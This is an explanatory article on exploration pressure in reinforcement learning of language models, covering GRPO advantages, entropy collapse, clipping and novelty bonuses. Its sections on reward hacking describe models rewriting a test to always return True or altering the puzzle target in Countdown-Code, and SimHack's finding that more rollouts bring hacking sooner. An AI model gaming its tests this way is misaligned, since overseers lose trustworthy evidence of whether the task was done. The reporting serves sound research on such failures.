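# Exploration pressure in reinforcement learning of language-model reasoners and agents

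## What does exploration mean when a language model is trained by reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Exploration means making attempts that differ from the usual ones. Without it, learning stalls, because training can strengthen only behaviour that has occurred. For example, a robot that never touches the door handle cannot earn the reward for opening the door.

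Developers now train large language models this way to improve them at mathematics, programming and agentic tasks (long jobs that involve software tools). *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) treats insufficient exploration as a key bottleneck of the method, since here too a model learns only from attempts it has sampled. *Exploration pressure* is anything in training that makes unusual attempts more likely to appear or more likely to earn reward.

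### One round of training

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3), and a random draw from these probabilities picks the next one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this in the field's usual terms. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the *policy*, the rule that gives each action its probability. Adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so in plain text generation all the randomness comes from the policy, and attempts vary only because it spreads its probability over more than one token.

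A round of training then goes as follows.

1. The training program takes a prompt, for example a maths problem with a known answer.
2. It samples a group of complete attempts, or *rollouts*, from the policy. Published experiments often use 16 to 64 per prompt.
3. A *verifier* scores each rollout. For mathematics this is usually a program that compares the final answer with the known one; for code it runs a set of tests. The usual score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It arrives only at the end, so the separate steps of the reasoning get no score of their own.
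4. The program converts each score into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better the rollout did than the rest of its group.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative one less probable.

The name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A common way to do step 4 is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced:

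advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or a wasted one. PPO, an older algorithm, commonly trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average as its baseline (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*).

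Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If 1 of 16 passes instead, the mean falls to 0.0625 and the standard deviation to 0.242, so the one success gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. For pass-or-fail scores, the formula simplifies to √(failures/successes) for a success and −√(successes/failures) for a failure. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this simpler form.

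If all the rollouts in a group score the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, whether all the rollouts pass or all fail. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. This makes better use of each update, but it doesn't help with problems the model never solves, because the filter removes them. Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, drop the division by the standard deviation, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that equal rewards still give zero advantage.

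So training depends heavily on how often a group contains both successes and failures, which is the main quantity studied in *Where Groups Split* (2026). If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group have the same outcome is p^G + (1 − p)^G. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of 8 and about 53% of groups of 64. Taking more rollouts is therefore the crudest kind of exploration pressure. It doesn't make rare behaviour more likely in any one attempt, but the behaviour turns up often enough across the group for training to reinforce it.

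When a rare success does occur, GRPO weights it heavily. The only success among 16 rollouts gets almost four times the weight of a success in a group where half the rollouts pass, although the verifier gave each of them a 1. GRPO's clipping limits how much credit one update can give for shifting a token's probability, but Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't change the size of the advantage. Not dividing by the standard deviation reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. The lone success then gets an advantage of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for a success in the balanced group.

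The large push is probably desirable on a hard problem with an open-ended answer, because a rare success there tends to reflect a rare piece of good reasoning. But a lucky guess gets the same push. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would give 4 correct rollouts in 16. Guessing can also succeed on ordinary maths problems. In the training set that Wang and colleagues examined, about a quarter of the answers are whole numbers between −10 and 10, and a random guess in that range is right about 5% of the time. They replaced GRPO's advantage with one that has a fixed size for correct rollouts, and a small model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 34.2 to 36.6. Nearly all of the gain came on benchmarks with few possible answers; on MATH-500, an open-answer test, the score fell by three points. This pattern fits their diagnosis, but also suggests that the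 extra weight on rare successes helps where guessing is hard.

### Measuring variety

*Entropy* measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is the sum of −p log p over every token in the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.08 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. At zero entropy, all the rollouts for a prompt would be identical, and learning would stop because there would be nothing to compare. Entropy often falls toward zero during training, which researchers call entropy collapse.

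The simplest control over this spread is *temperature*, a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 2 changes a 90/10 split between two tokens to 75/25, while a temperature of 0.5 changes it to about 99/1. But raising the temperature may only make the model phrase the same solution in more ways. Yang, Jiang and colleagues find that most exploration methods share this weakness because they act on single tokens rather than on the overall strategy of a solution.

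Whether the variety is any use is a separate matter, and *pass@k* is the usual measure of it: the chance that at least one of k rollouts solves a problem. For a single problem with success probability p, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@100 of 63%. Over a whole benchmark researchers average the values for the separate problems, and then the single-attempt score no longer determines the rest. Take two models that both score 50% on a benchmark of two problems. One solves each problem half the time, and its pass@10 is 99.9%. The other always solves one problem and never the other, and it stays at 50% however many attempts it gets. RLVR seems to move models towards the second pattern: *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites growing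 evidence that pass@1 rises in training while pass@k at large k falls, sometimes below that of the starting model.

In practice p has to be estimated, and putting the estimate into the formula gives results that are consistently too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) corrects this by drawing n rollouts, with n at least k, counting the c successes, and computing the chance that a random choice of k of the n rollouts includes at least one success.

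### Staying close to the start, and cheating the test

A *KL penalty* discourages exploration by reducing the reward when the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, over text that the policy produces. If training has raised a token's probability from 10% to 40%, the penalty for that token is β × ln 4, or about 0.055 with β at 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*.

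The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty as a safeguard, because a policy that only maximises a learned reward may exploit the errors in it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports that some recent work on reasoning drops the penalty as needlessly conservative. The penalty makes it harder to move towards new solutions, but it also helps preserve the starting model's variety and slows any drift into behaviour that the scoring rule wrongly rewards.

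Such behaviour is called a *reward hack*, or exploit, which is a response that scores well through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple coding example. The model gets some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For example, it can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 by writing 3 × 5 + 7. One file holds the puzzle, another holds the test, and the model can change both. It is supposed to fill in the expression, but it can hack the reward by rewriting the test so that it always returns True, or by replacing the target with the value of an easier expression.

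The training reward combines the result of the test file with a basic reward for correct formatting, but includes no check against the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues run that check separately, where the model cannot access it, and count a hack whenever the test passes but the check fails. Few real training environments allow such a clean count, because a true measure of success is often impractical or impossible to compute.

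### Three routes for exploration pressure

Exploration pressure can come from how responses are sampled, what earns reward, or which tasks are chosen. The survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues covers methods for all three.

Sampling methods for exploration include using larger groups of rollouts, raising the temperature, and adding terms to the training objective that keep entropy high. They also include tree search, which branches a rollout at the tokens where the policy is least certain, so that the sampling budget goes to points where the rollout could take meaningfully different paths.

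The main way to encourage exploration through the reward is a novelty bonus. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) add to the correctness score an amount that grows with the difference between a rollout's internal representation and those of the other rollouts in its group. When every rollout in a group fails, the bonus makes their rewards unequal, so the group still produces an update, which favours the unusual rollouts. But the policy can exploit the bonus as well as the correctness score, for instance by producing incoherent text when the bonus rewards improbable tokens.

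Training tasks determine which behaviour can succeed. A trainer can order problems from easy to hard, or start the model partway through a solution and move the starting point back as the model improves. In self-play, the model both writes and attempts the problems. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that such tasks help only while they stay diverse, solvable and relevant.

### Why the older methods do not carry over directly

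Many exploration methods in reinforcement learning come from games and robotics, where the learner starts with no knowledge. One classical method counts how often the learner has visited each situation and adds a reward bonus for rarely visited ones. Counts are almost useless for text because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^510 texts of 100 tokens, so practically every long rollout is new. Long reasoning makes the search even harder. If each of 50 steps is right 95% of the time and a single error ruins the attempt, only about 8% of attempts succeed.

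The search is possible because a pretrained model has learned strong tendencies from human text and gives almost no probability to the gibberish that fills most of this space. The same tendencies also limit which responses it samples. Tuyls and colleagues observe that standard GRPO makes no progress if the starting model almost never produces a rewarded response.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure this with a quantity they call coverage. For each response, they divide the probability that the best policy gives it by the probability that the starting model gives it, and coverage is the largest of these ratios. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a good one appears. If the best policy would write a certain proof half the time and the starting model writes it once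 in a million attempts, the ratio for that proof is 500,000.

Passive exploration, which samples from the current policy and reinforces what works, can need about that many scored attempts in the worst case. Active exploration seeks diverse and informative responses, and can need far fewer. But Foster and colleagues prove that, within their framework, no algorithm fully avoids the effects of poor coverage, because the computer must still generate the samples from which to choose. Their proofs concern a simplified class of models, so the result is only a guide for full-sized networks.

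### The same score for a discovery and an exploit

GRPO computes the advantage from the scores alone. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts fail a hard programming task and one passes. The passing rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 whether it contains an algorithm that the model had almost never written before or rewrites the test. Both responses would have been improbable under the starting policy, and exploration pressure brings out improbable responses, so pressure meant to produce new honest methods may also produce exploits.

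Both answers are consistent with the arithmetic. If the extra exploration also finds seven honest solutions in the same group, the exploit's advantage drops from 3.87 to 1, and the honest solutions' combined advantage is seven times that of the exploit. If it finds no honest solutions, only the exploit is rewarded.

Some evidence already supports this worry. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes. They defined the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, and found that onset came sooner with more rollouts per prompt. The rate of hacking before training did not by itself determine when onset came. One policy that initially hacked more than another took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times.

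## Why do a model's answers narrow during training, and what slows the narrowing?

Sampling more rollouts helps only while the rollouts differ, and in most training runs they grow more alike. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models for 2,400 gradient steps each. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 steps, and the last 1,600 steps added little to the score. The drop in entropy starts with how each update changes the next-token probabilities.

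### How one update changes entropy

A language model gives every token a raw score, the logit z. The token's probability p is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary, so raising one logit takes probability away from every other token. Differentiating the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, gives the effect of a small rise in one token's logit:

change in H per unit of z = p × (−log p − H)

The term −log p is the token's *surprisal*, which is large for unlikely tokens, and H is the average surprisal. Raising the logit of a token that is more surprising than average therefore raises entropy, and raising the logit of a less surprising one lowers it. An update changes every logit by some amount Δz. Adding up the effects gives

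ΔH ≈ Σ p × (−log p − H) × Δz = −Cov(log p, Δz)

Here Cov is the covariance, with each token weighted by its probability. It is positive, and entropy falls, when the tokens that were already likely get the larger increases.

A choice among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits). Doubling the weight of the most common token and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1 gives 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, and entropy falls to 0.58. Doubling the weight of the rarest token instead gives 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18, and entropy rises to 0.91. Doubling a token's weight adds log 2 to its logit, so the formula predicts entropy changes of −0.22 and +0.10, compared with actual changes of −0.22 and +0.11.

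The logit change Δz depends on the training algorithm. In the natural policy gradient, an idealised method that is easy to analyse, a token's logit changes in proportion to its advantage A, so ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A), where η is the learning rate. In the plain policy gradient, the change is proportional to p × A. With either method, entropy falls when tokens that are already more probable also tend to have higher advantages.

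That is usually the case, because a pretrained model's confidence is a fair guide to whether it is right. Cui and colleagues checked the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, by computing the covariance over whole responses to each prompt. The covariance closely tracked the loss of entropy at each step and stayed positive throughout the run. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, where the likely answers are often wrong and the reward therefore favours them less consistently.

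Some narrowing is just learning, since a policy that always gives the one right answer has zero entropy. Narrowing does harm when it happens before the model has sampled better solutions.

### Does the model trade entropy for score?

In runs with nothing in place to preserve entropy, Cui and colleagues found that one curve links entropy to the validation score R:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b are fitted to each model and training set. At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1, so the curve implies a ceiling of b − a. Suppose a model scores 20% when its entropy is 1 nat and 35% when its entropy has fallen to 0.5 nats. Then a is about 0.14 and b is about 0.58, which puts the ceiling at 44% however long training continues.

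The fit held across mathematics and coding tasks and four families of base models (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve on one model, which suggests the constants depend on the model and the data.

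Entropy and score both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other. Such a curve is therefore not enough to conclude that the model raises its score by losing entropy and stops improving when entropy runs out. Cui and colleagues also note that other models, and training on text from outside the policy, have shown different patterns.

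A more direct test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still rises. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measuring the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training and using an adjustable bonus to keep it near that level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, kept rising and passed that of the ordinary run, which had levelled off early. So a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy, and the ceiling applies at most to runs where entropy isn't controlled.

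### Clipping narrows the policy even when rewards are random

Part of the narrowing comes from clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherits from PPO, and does not depend on which answers are right. The training program usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that produced them. For each token, the program therefore tracks the ratio of the new probability to the old. It stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the ratio passes 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio drops below 0.8.

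Because the limit applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, unlikely tokens can gain less probability in absolute terms. A token at 1% can rise to about 1.2% per batch, while one at 60% can rise to 72%. A token at 90% never reaches the upper limit, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%.

Random rewards isolate this effect. If a coin flip replaces the verifier, advantages have no connection to the responses, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. The three-token example shows why. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how entropy changes when one token is sampled and rewarded. Per unit of step size, entropy falls by 0.14 if the sampled token is the common one, which has probability 0.7. It rises by 0.33 for the token with probability 0.2 and by 0.32 for the token with probability 0.1. These changes cancel on average, because 0.7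 × 0.14 = 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.32. *STARE* proves that they cancel for any set of probabilities.

In real runs entropy falls anyway. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall to clipping, which the covariance formula leaves out. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy, because it mostly stops less likely tokens from gaining more probability, while the lower limit raises entropy, because it mostly stops such tokens from losing more. The proof depends on the policy putting most of its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained models do, so the result may not hold for an untrained network.

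Jin and colleagues' experiments with real rewards fit this account. Loosening the lower clipping limit made the collapse worse, and tightening it helped. Removing clipping left more entropy than the standard setting did, and it did not destabilise training when there were few updates per batch.

Rounding can have a similar effect. Many training programs store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that this rounding biases the measured ratio upwards, so tokens hit the upper limit too early and the lower one too late. They kept the log-probabilities in full precision and trained in a more exact 16-bit format. With these changes, entropy rose on one agent task where it had collapsed under the same algorithm. Some reported collapses may therefore be due to numerical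 error.

Chen and colleagues also looked at whether the narrowing itself is useful. Under random rewards, scores improved in several model families, including Llama and Qwen. But lower entropy did not explain the gains, and reducing entropy was not enough to produce them.

### A balance between two kinds of update

Work from 2026 describes the whole process as a balance between token updates that raise entropy and token updates that lower it. Luo and colleagues distinguish four cases:

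| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a single successful rollout reinforces both likely tokens, which narrows the model's distribution, and unlikely ones, which broadens it. Likely tokens are far more numerous, but each unlikely one has a larger effect, so the two effects would cancel if rewards were unrelated to token probability. The distribution narrows because likely tokens lead to success more often.

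The fall in entropy then reinforces itself, because as the policy concentrates, unlikely tokens appear in fewer rollouts and fewer updates push entropy back up. But at least with long responses and large batches, the net change in entropy is small compared with the opposing increases and decreases that produce it. Luo and colleagues calculate that a slight change in the weight of the unlikely tokens is then enough to reverse the fall.

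In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that entropy-lowering updates heavily dominated the first 50 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while average entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero. The same thing happened when they made only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, so clipping can't be the whole cause of the drop.

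Petrenko and colleagues got a milder result with single updates. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO, a similar algorithm run with one update per batch, lost considerably less. They expect even RLOO to reduce entropy when the starting model's confidence already matches the reward closely. This is likely when a mathematics model trains on mathematics, which may explain why Xu and colleagues saw a full collapse. Jin and colleagues add that extra updates per batch amplify any rise or fall in entropy already under way, and that less varied training problems make the collapse worse.

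### Paying for entropy, or sampling at a higher temperature

The oldest remedy is to add an entropy bonus, α × H, to the training objective. The bonus raises the probability of every unlikely token, whether the token leads to a new solution, a reward hack or gibberish.

The coefficient α is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little influence and that 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but the score was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered the score. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports the same problem in small runs with a search agent. A weak bonus did not prevent the collapse, and a strong one turned the output into noise. No fixed value worked throughout, because the pressure on entropy changed during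 training.

An adaptive coefficient works better than a fixed one. Jin and colleagues applied the bonus only when entropy was below a target. They raised the coefficient by a fixed amount after each step below the target and lowered it by the same amount after each step above it. With this bonus, they found that accuracy can rise while entropy holds steady.

Raising the sampling temperature acts earlier, on the rollouts. It flattens the distribution by a fixed factor but doesn't change the training pressure. If training has pushed the common token to 99%, a temperature of 2 still gives it about 88%. The rollouts also no longer come from the policy that the program is updating, so the program has to correct for the mismatch. Cui and colleagues sampled their training rollouts at a temperature of 1 and changed the update instead, and most of the newer methods do the same.

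### Loosening the upper clip

*DAPO* introduces Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token with a 1% probability can then reach 1.28% before clipping stops training from raising it further. The change is simple and widely used, but its effect varies.

Raising the upper clipping limit increased entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments. With the higher limit, Cui and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.8 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.6 for GRPO, and their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 47.2, compared with 45.8. The early benefit faded as training became unstable. In Verma's search agent, the higher limit only delayed the collapse, and in some of Petrenko and colleagues' agent runs, entropy grew without control. The setting has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch,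 because all the probability ratios stay at 1.

ADAPO, one of two methods that Petrenko and colleagues propose, adjusts the limit during training to keep entropy near its initial level. The allowed rise starts at 28%. After each round, ADAPO multiplies it by 1.05 if entropy is below its initial level and by 0.95 if entropy is above it, always keeping the allowed rise between 20% and 32%. On mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps, ADAPO scored higher than the fixed setting and kept entropy steady.

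### Restraining a few tokens

Cui and colleagues base their own remedies on the covariance. For each token in a batch, they subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. Most of these products are tiny. At the first step of one run, the mean was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, so a small group of tokens accounted for a large share of the narrowing.

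*Clip-Cov* randomly selects tokens with products between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. *KL-Cov* selects the tokens with the highest products, 0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the larger one, and penalises any change from the policy that generated them. This penalty discourages large changes in a single update, but it doesn't keep the model close to where it started training.

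On the 7-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average was 38.6 with GRPO, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 45.8, 50.3 and 52.2. In the larger model, KL-Cov scored about 15 points higher than GRPO on each of two AIME competitions and kept entropy at more than ten times GRPO's level late in training. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because pretraining had left it with more to discover through exploration.

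Xu and colleagues later tested Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on other models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Clip-Cov averaged 50.7 and KL-Cov 50.5, well above ordinary GRPO's 45.5, but GRPO with a single update per batch reached 50.1 without any entropy control. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, single-update GRPO scored 50.1, ahead of Clip-Cov at 48.9 and KL-Cov at 49.2. Much of the apparent benefit of entropy control may therefore come from offsetting the harm caused by repeated updates on each batch.

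### Changing the advantage

REPO, Petrenko and colleagues' other method, corrects each token's advantage for how likely the token was:

new advantage = A − β × (log p − average log p)

The bracket is negative for an unlikely token, so a positive β raises that token's advantage and lowers a likely token's. In the main variant tested, β is a small number ζ times the size of the advantage. With ζ = 0.05, the token with probability 0.1 in the earlier example has its advantage raised from 1.73 to 1.86 if its rollout succeeds. If the rollout fails, the penalty shrinks from −0.58 to −0.54. The program doubles ζ when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above, and can reverse ζ's sign if entropy keeps growing.

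REPO beat GRPO on both AppWorld and AIME, but the best AppWorld result in the same work came from plain RLOO with the numerical fixes and one update per batch. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, the highest score on the benchmark at the time. The case for REPO and ADAPO is mainly practical, because large systems run faster when data collection and training overlap, and strict single updates prevent this.

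Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, works with single updates. It adds up the entropy-raising effects in a batch, U, and the entropy-lowering ones, D, and computes

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

OPEFO then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If the lowering flow D is 3 and the raising flow U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both flows become 1.5. OPEFO averaged 52.4 over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1 for the same training without it, and gained 1.8 points on the Qwen3 model. Adjusting only one of the two flows raised the average only slightly, to 50.8 or 50.3. Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the test benchmarks, so all of these scores are somewhat inflated.

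### Choosing where to explore

Most tokens in a long solution are routine, such as those that finish a word, repeat a number or close a bracket. Varying them is of little use, so several methods try to encourage variety where the solution could go differently.

STARE gives extra weight to the tokens with the highest surprisal in successful rollouts, and one version also weakens the penalty on such tokens in failed rollouts. It does this only while average entropy is below a target, and otherwise training follows GRPO. Luo and colleagues tested it on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on short and long reasoning and on tasks with tools. It beat *DAPO* and other methods by 4–8% on two AIME competitions, and entropy stayed near the target for thousands of steps. Jin and colleagues adjust the weight of all tokens in successful rollouts, which is a coarser version of the same idea.

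*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates its entropy bonus on positions where the choice of next token is close. It finds them by scoring each position on how evenly probability is spread over the plausible next tokens and how close the second choice is to the first. The second measure is twice the runner-up's probability divided by the sum of the top two. A tie gives 1, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 give 0.44, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. PAEC also adds a penalty if entropy at the high-scoring positions falls below a set fraction of its early level.

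On a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five mathematics benchmarks, majority voting over several answers scored 41.6% with PAEC and 35.5% with GRPO. Average single-answer accuracy rose less, from 30.3% with GRPO to 32.7% with PAEC, and two rival methods scored 32.4% and 32.3%. PAEC's single answers were therefore barely more accurate than its rivals', but the correct answer won the vote more often than with GRPO. Both the penalty and the selection of positions contributed to the voting score, which fell to 38.8% without the penalty and 38.3% without the selection.

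### Agents can go the other way

Entropy doesn't always fall during training with tools. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents on household tasks in a text world (AlfWorld) and on shopping in a simulated web store (WebShop). Entropy first fell while the models learned the required format for actions. It then rose sharply and subsided in cycles that continued through training.

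Their explanation starts from an assumption in the covariance formula above, that each token in each context has its own logit, so an update to one response leaves the others unchanged. In a real network, all responses share the same parameters. Agent rollouts on the same task contain the same menus, commands and formats, so the model represents successes and failures similarly. Lowering the probability of a failed rollout therefore lowers the probability of successful ones too. Because these well-formed rollouts were the likely ones, the covariance between probability and change turns negative, and entropy rises. The flatter policy produces more varied rollouts, which interfere less with one another, so the successful ones regain probability. The policy then concentrates on them again, which leads to the next eruption.

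The extra variety was mostly useless. During eruptions, the models repeated more sentences and more often chose product attributes that were not on the page, and reward stalled or fell. Li and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the internal representations of correct and incorrect rollouts apart. The term raised Qwen2.5-7B's AlfWorld score by 2.8 points and its WebShop success by 3.1. With it, a Llama model whose training had collapsed to 0% success reached 80%.

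Entropy also falls in other agents. In Verma's search agent, it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a sharp collapse in a research agent that can use its search and image tools for up to 75 turns per task. Early choices matter a great deal for this agent because the first few searches determine which evidence it ever sees. Rollouts are also slow, with one batch of 512 taking up to 36 minutes to collect.

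Tai and colleagues use a program that intervenes only if, over several checks in a row, entropy has dropped by more than a set amount while the average outcome score has stayed within a narrow band. The program then restores the model and the optimiser's internal state from a checkpoint before the drop, and training resumes with a stronger entropy bonus (a coefficient of 0.005) and a learning rate cut from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. They prefer this to a permanent bonus because early training already contains plenty of exploration, and a bonus then can interfere with reinforcing what works.

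After one such rescue, which started from step 20, entropy recovered and the validation score rose above that of the original continuation. This was a single run, and the bonus and learning rate changed together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The reported score of 42.3% at step 25 was measured with a limit of 75 tool turns. With a limit of 50, the final agent scored 35.7% on the same benchmark.

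### Is entropy the same thing as exploration?

If it were, runs with higher entropy would solve more problems given many attempts. Xu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B allows a rough test:

| Training method | Entropy during training | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | pass@32, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | falls to near zero | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | falls to near zero | 50.1 | 61.3 |
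| GRPO with entropy bonus | grows out of control after about 400 steps | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| GRPO with looser upper clip | oscillates | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| OPEFO | stays stable | 52.4 | 62.4 |

The run with the entropy bonus had the most randomness and the worst pass@32. Late in that run, entropy and response length both rose sharply, but the longer responses did not produce additional solutions. The single-update run collapsed but still had the second-best result in both columns.

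The smaller differences in the last column mean little. The test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and OPEFO leads the collapsed single-update run by about a third of a problem. The entropy bonus trails GRPO by roughly three problems, which is harder to dismiss, but its reported pass@16 (43.9) is lower than its pass@8 (46.9). More attempts at the same problems cannot lower the chance of at least one success, so those two figures contain some error or inconsistency.

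Entropy averaged over tokens is also a poor measure of variety in methods. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token solution and chooses evenly between two methods at one point, with every other token certain. That choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats but adds only 0.0007 to the average. Ten such choices allow 1,024 different solutions but raise the average to only 0.007, which looks like total collapse on a training chart. A model can also have a high average because it varies its wording while always using the same method.

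Across their runs, Jin and colleagues found that entropy had almost no correlation with average accuracy on most mathematics benchmarks, and a strong negative correlation (−0.89) on a coding benchmark that was not part of the training. Entropy was more closely related to pass@64 on mathematics, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.59. So higher entropy goes with somewhat better coverage over many attempts, at least in the domain of training, but this doesn't settle whether training finds solutions beyond the starting model's reach.

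Petrenko and colleagues found that the total entropy over a run predicted test accuracy better than the entropy at the end. Runs that differed only in their last steps performed about equally well. That makes sense if variety is useful mainly while the model is still looking for better solutions. The relation was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME. The researchers suspect this is because the Qwen3 models had already trained so much on competition mathematics that they had little left to explore.

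Entropy collapse can also make it harder for a model to learn a new task later. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. In both orders, the models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned the second task much less well than those trained with *DAPO* or REPO, averaged over three runs each.

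## How can training reward a model for trying something new?

Preserving entropy keeps a model's options open, but the variety may not reach the method of solution. A novelty bonus is more direct, because it pays each complete response for being unusual:

reward = correctness + β × novelty

The coefficient β sets how much weight novelty gets in the reward. Before using a novelty bonus, a trainer has to decide what makes two responses different and which responses to compare.

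### Different in what, and from what?

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of three responses that reach the same answer to x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The first applies the quadratic formula and writes out every step. The second uses different tokens but the same method, applying the formula and simplifying at once. The third uses a different method, factorising the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0.

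A bonus based on wording would therefore reward the difference between the first two responses, and one based on final answers would treat all three as identical. Only a bonus based on method would single out the factorisation. Hidden states, the model's internal numerical representations of a text, reflect both meaning and wording, so a bonus based on them would respond to differences in either.

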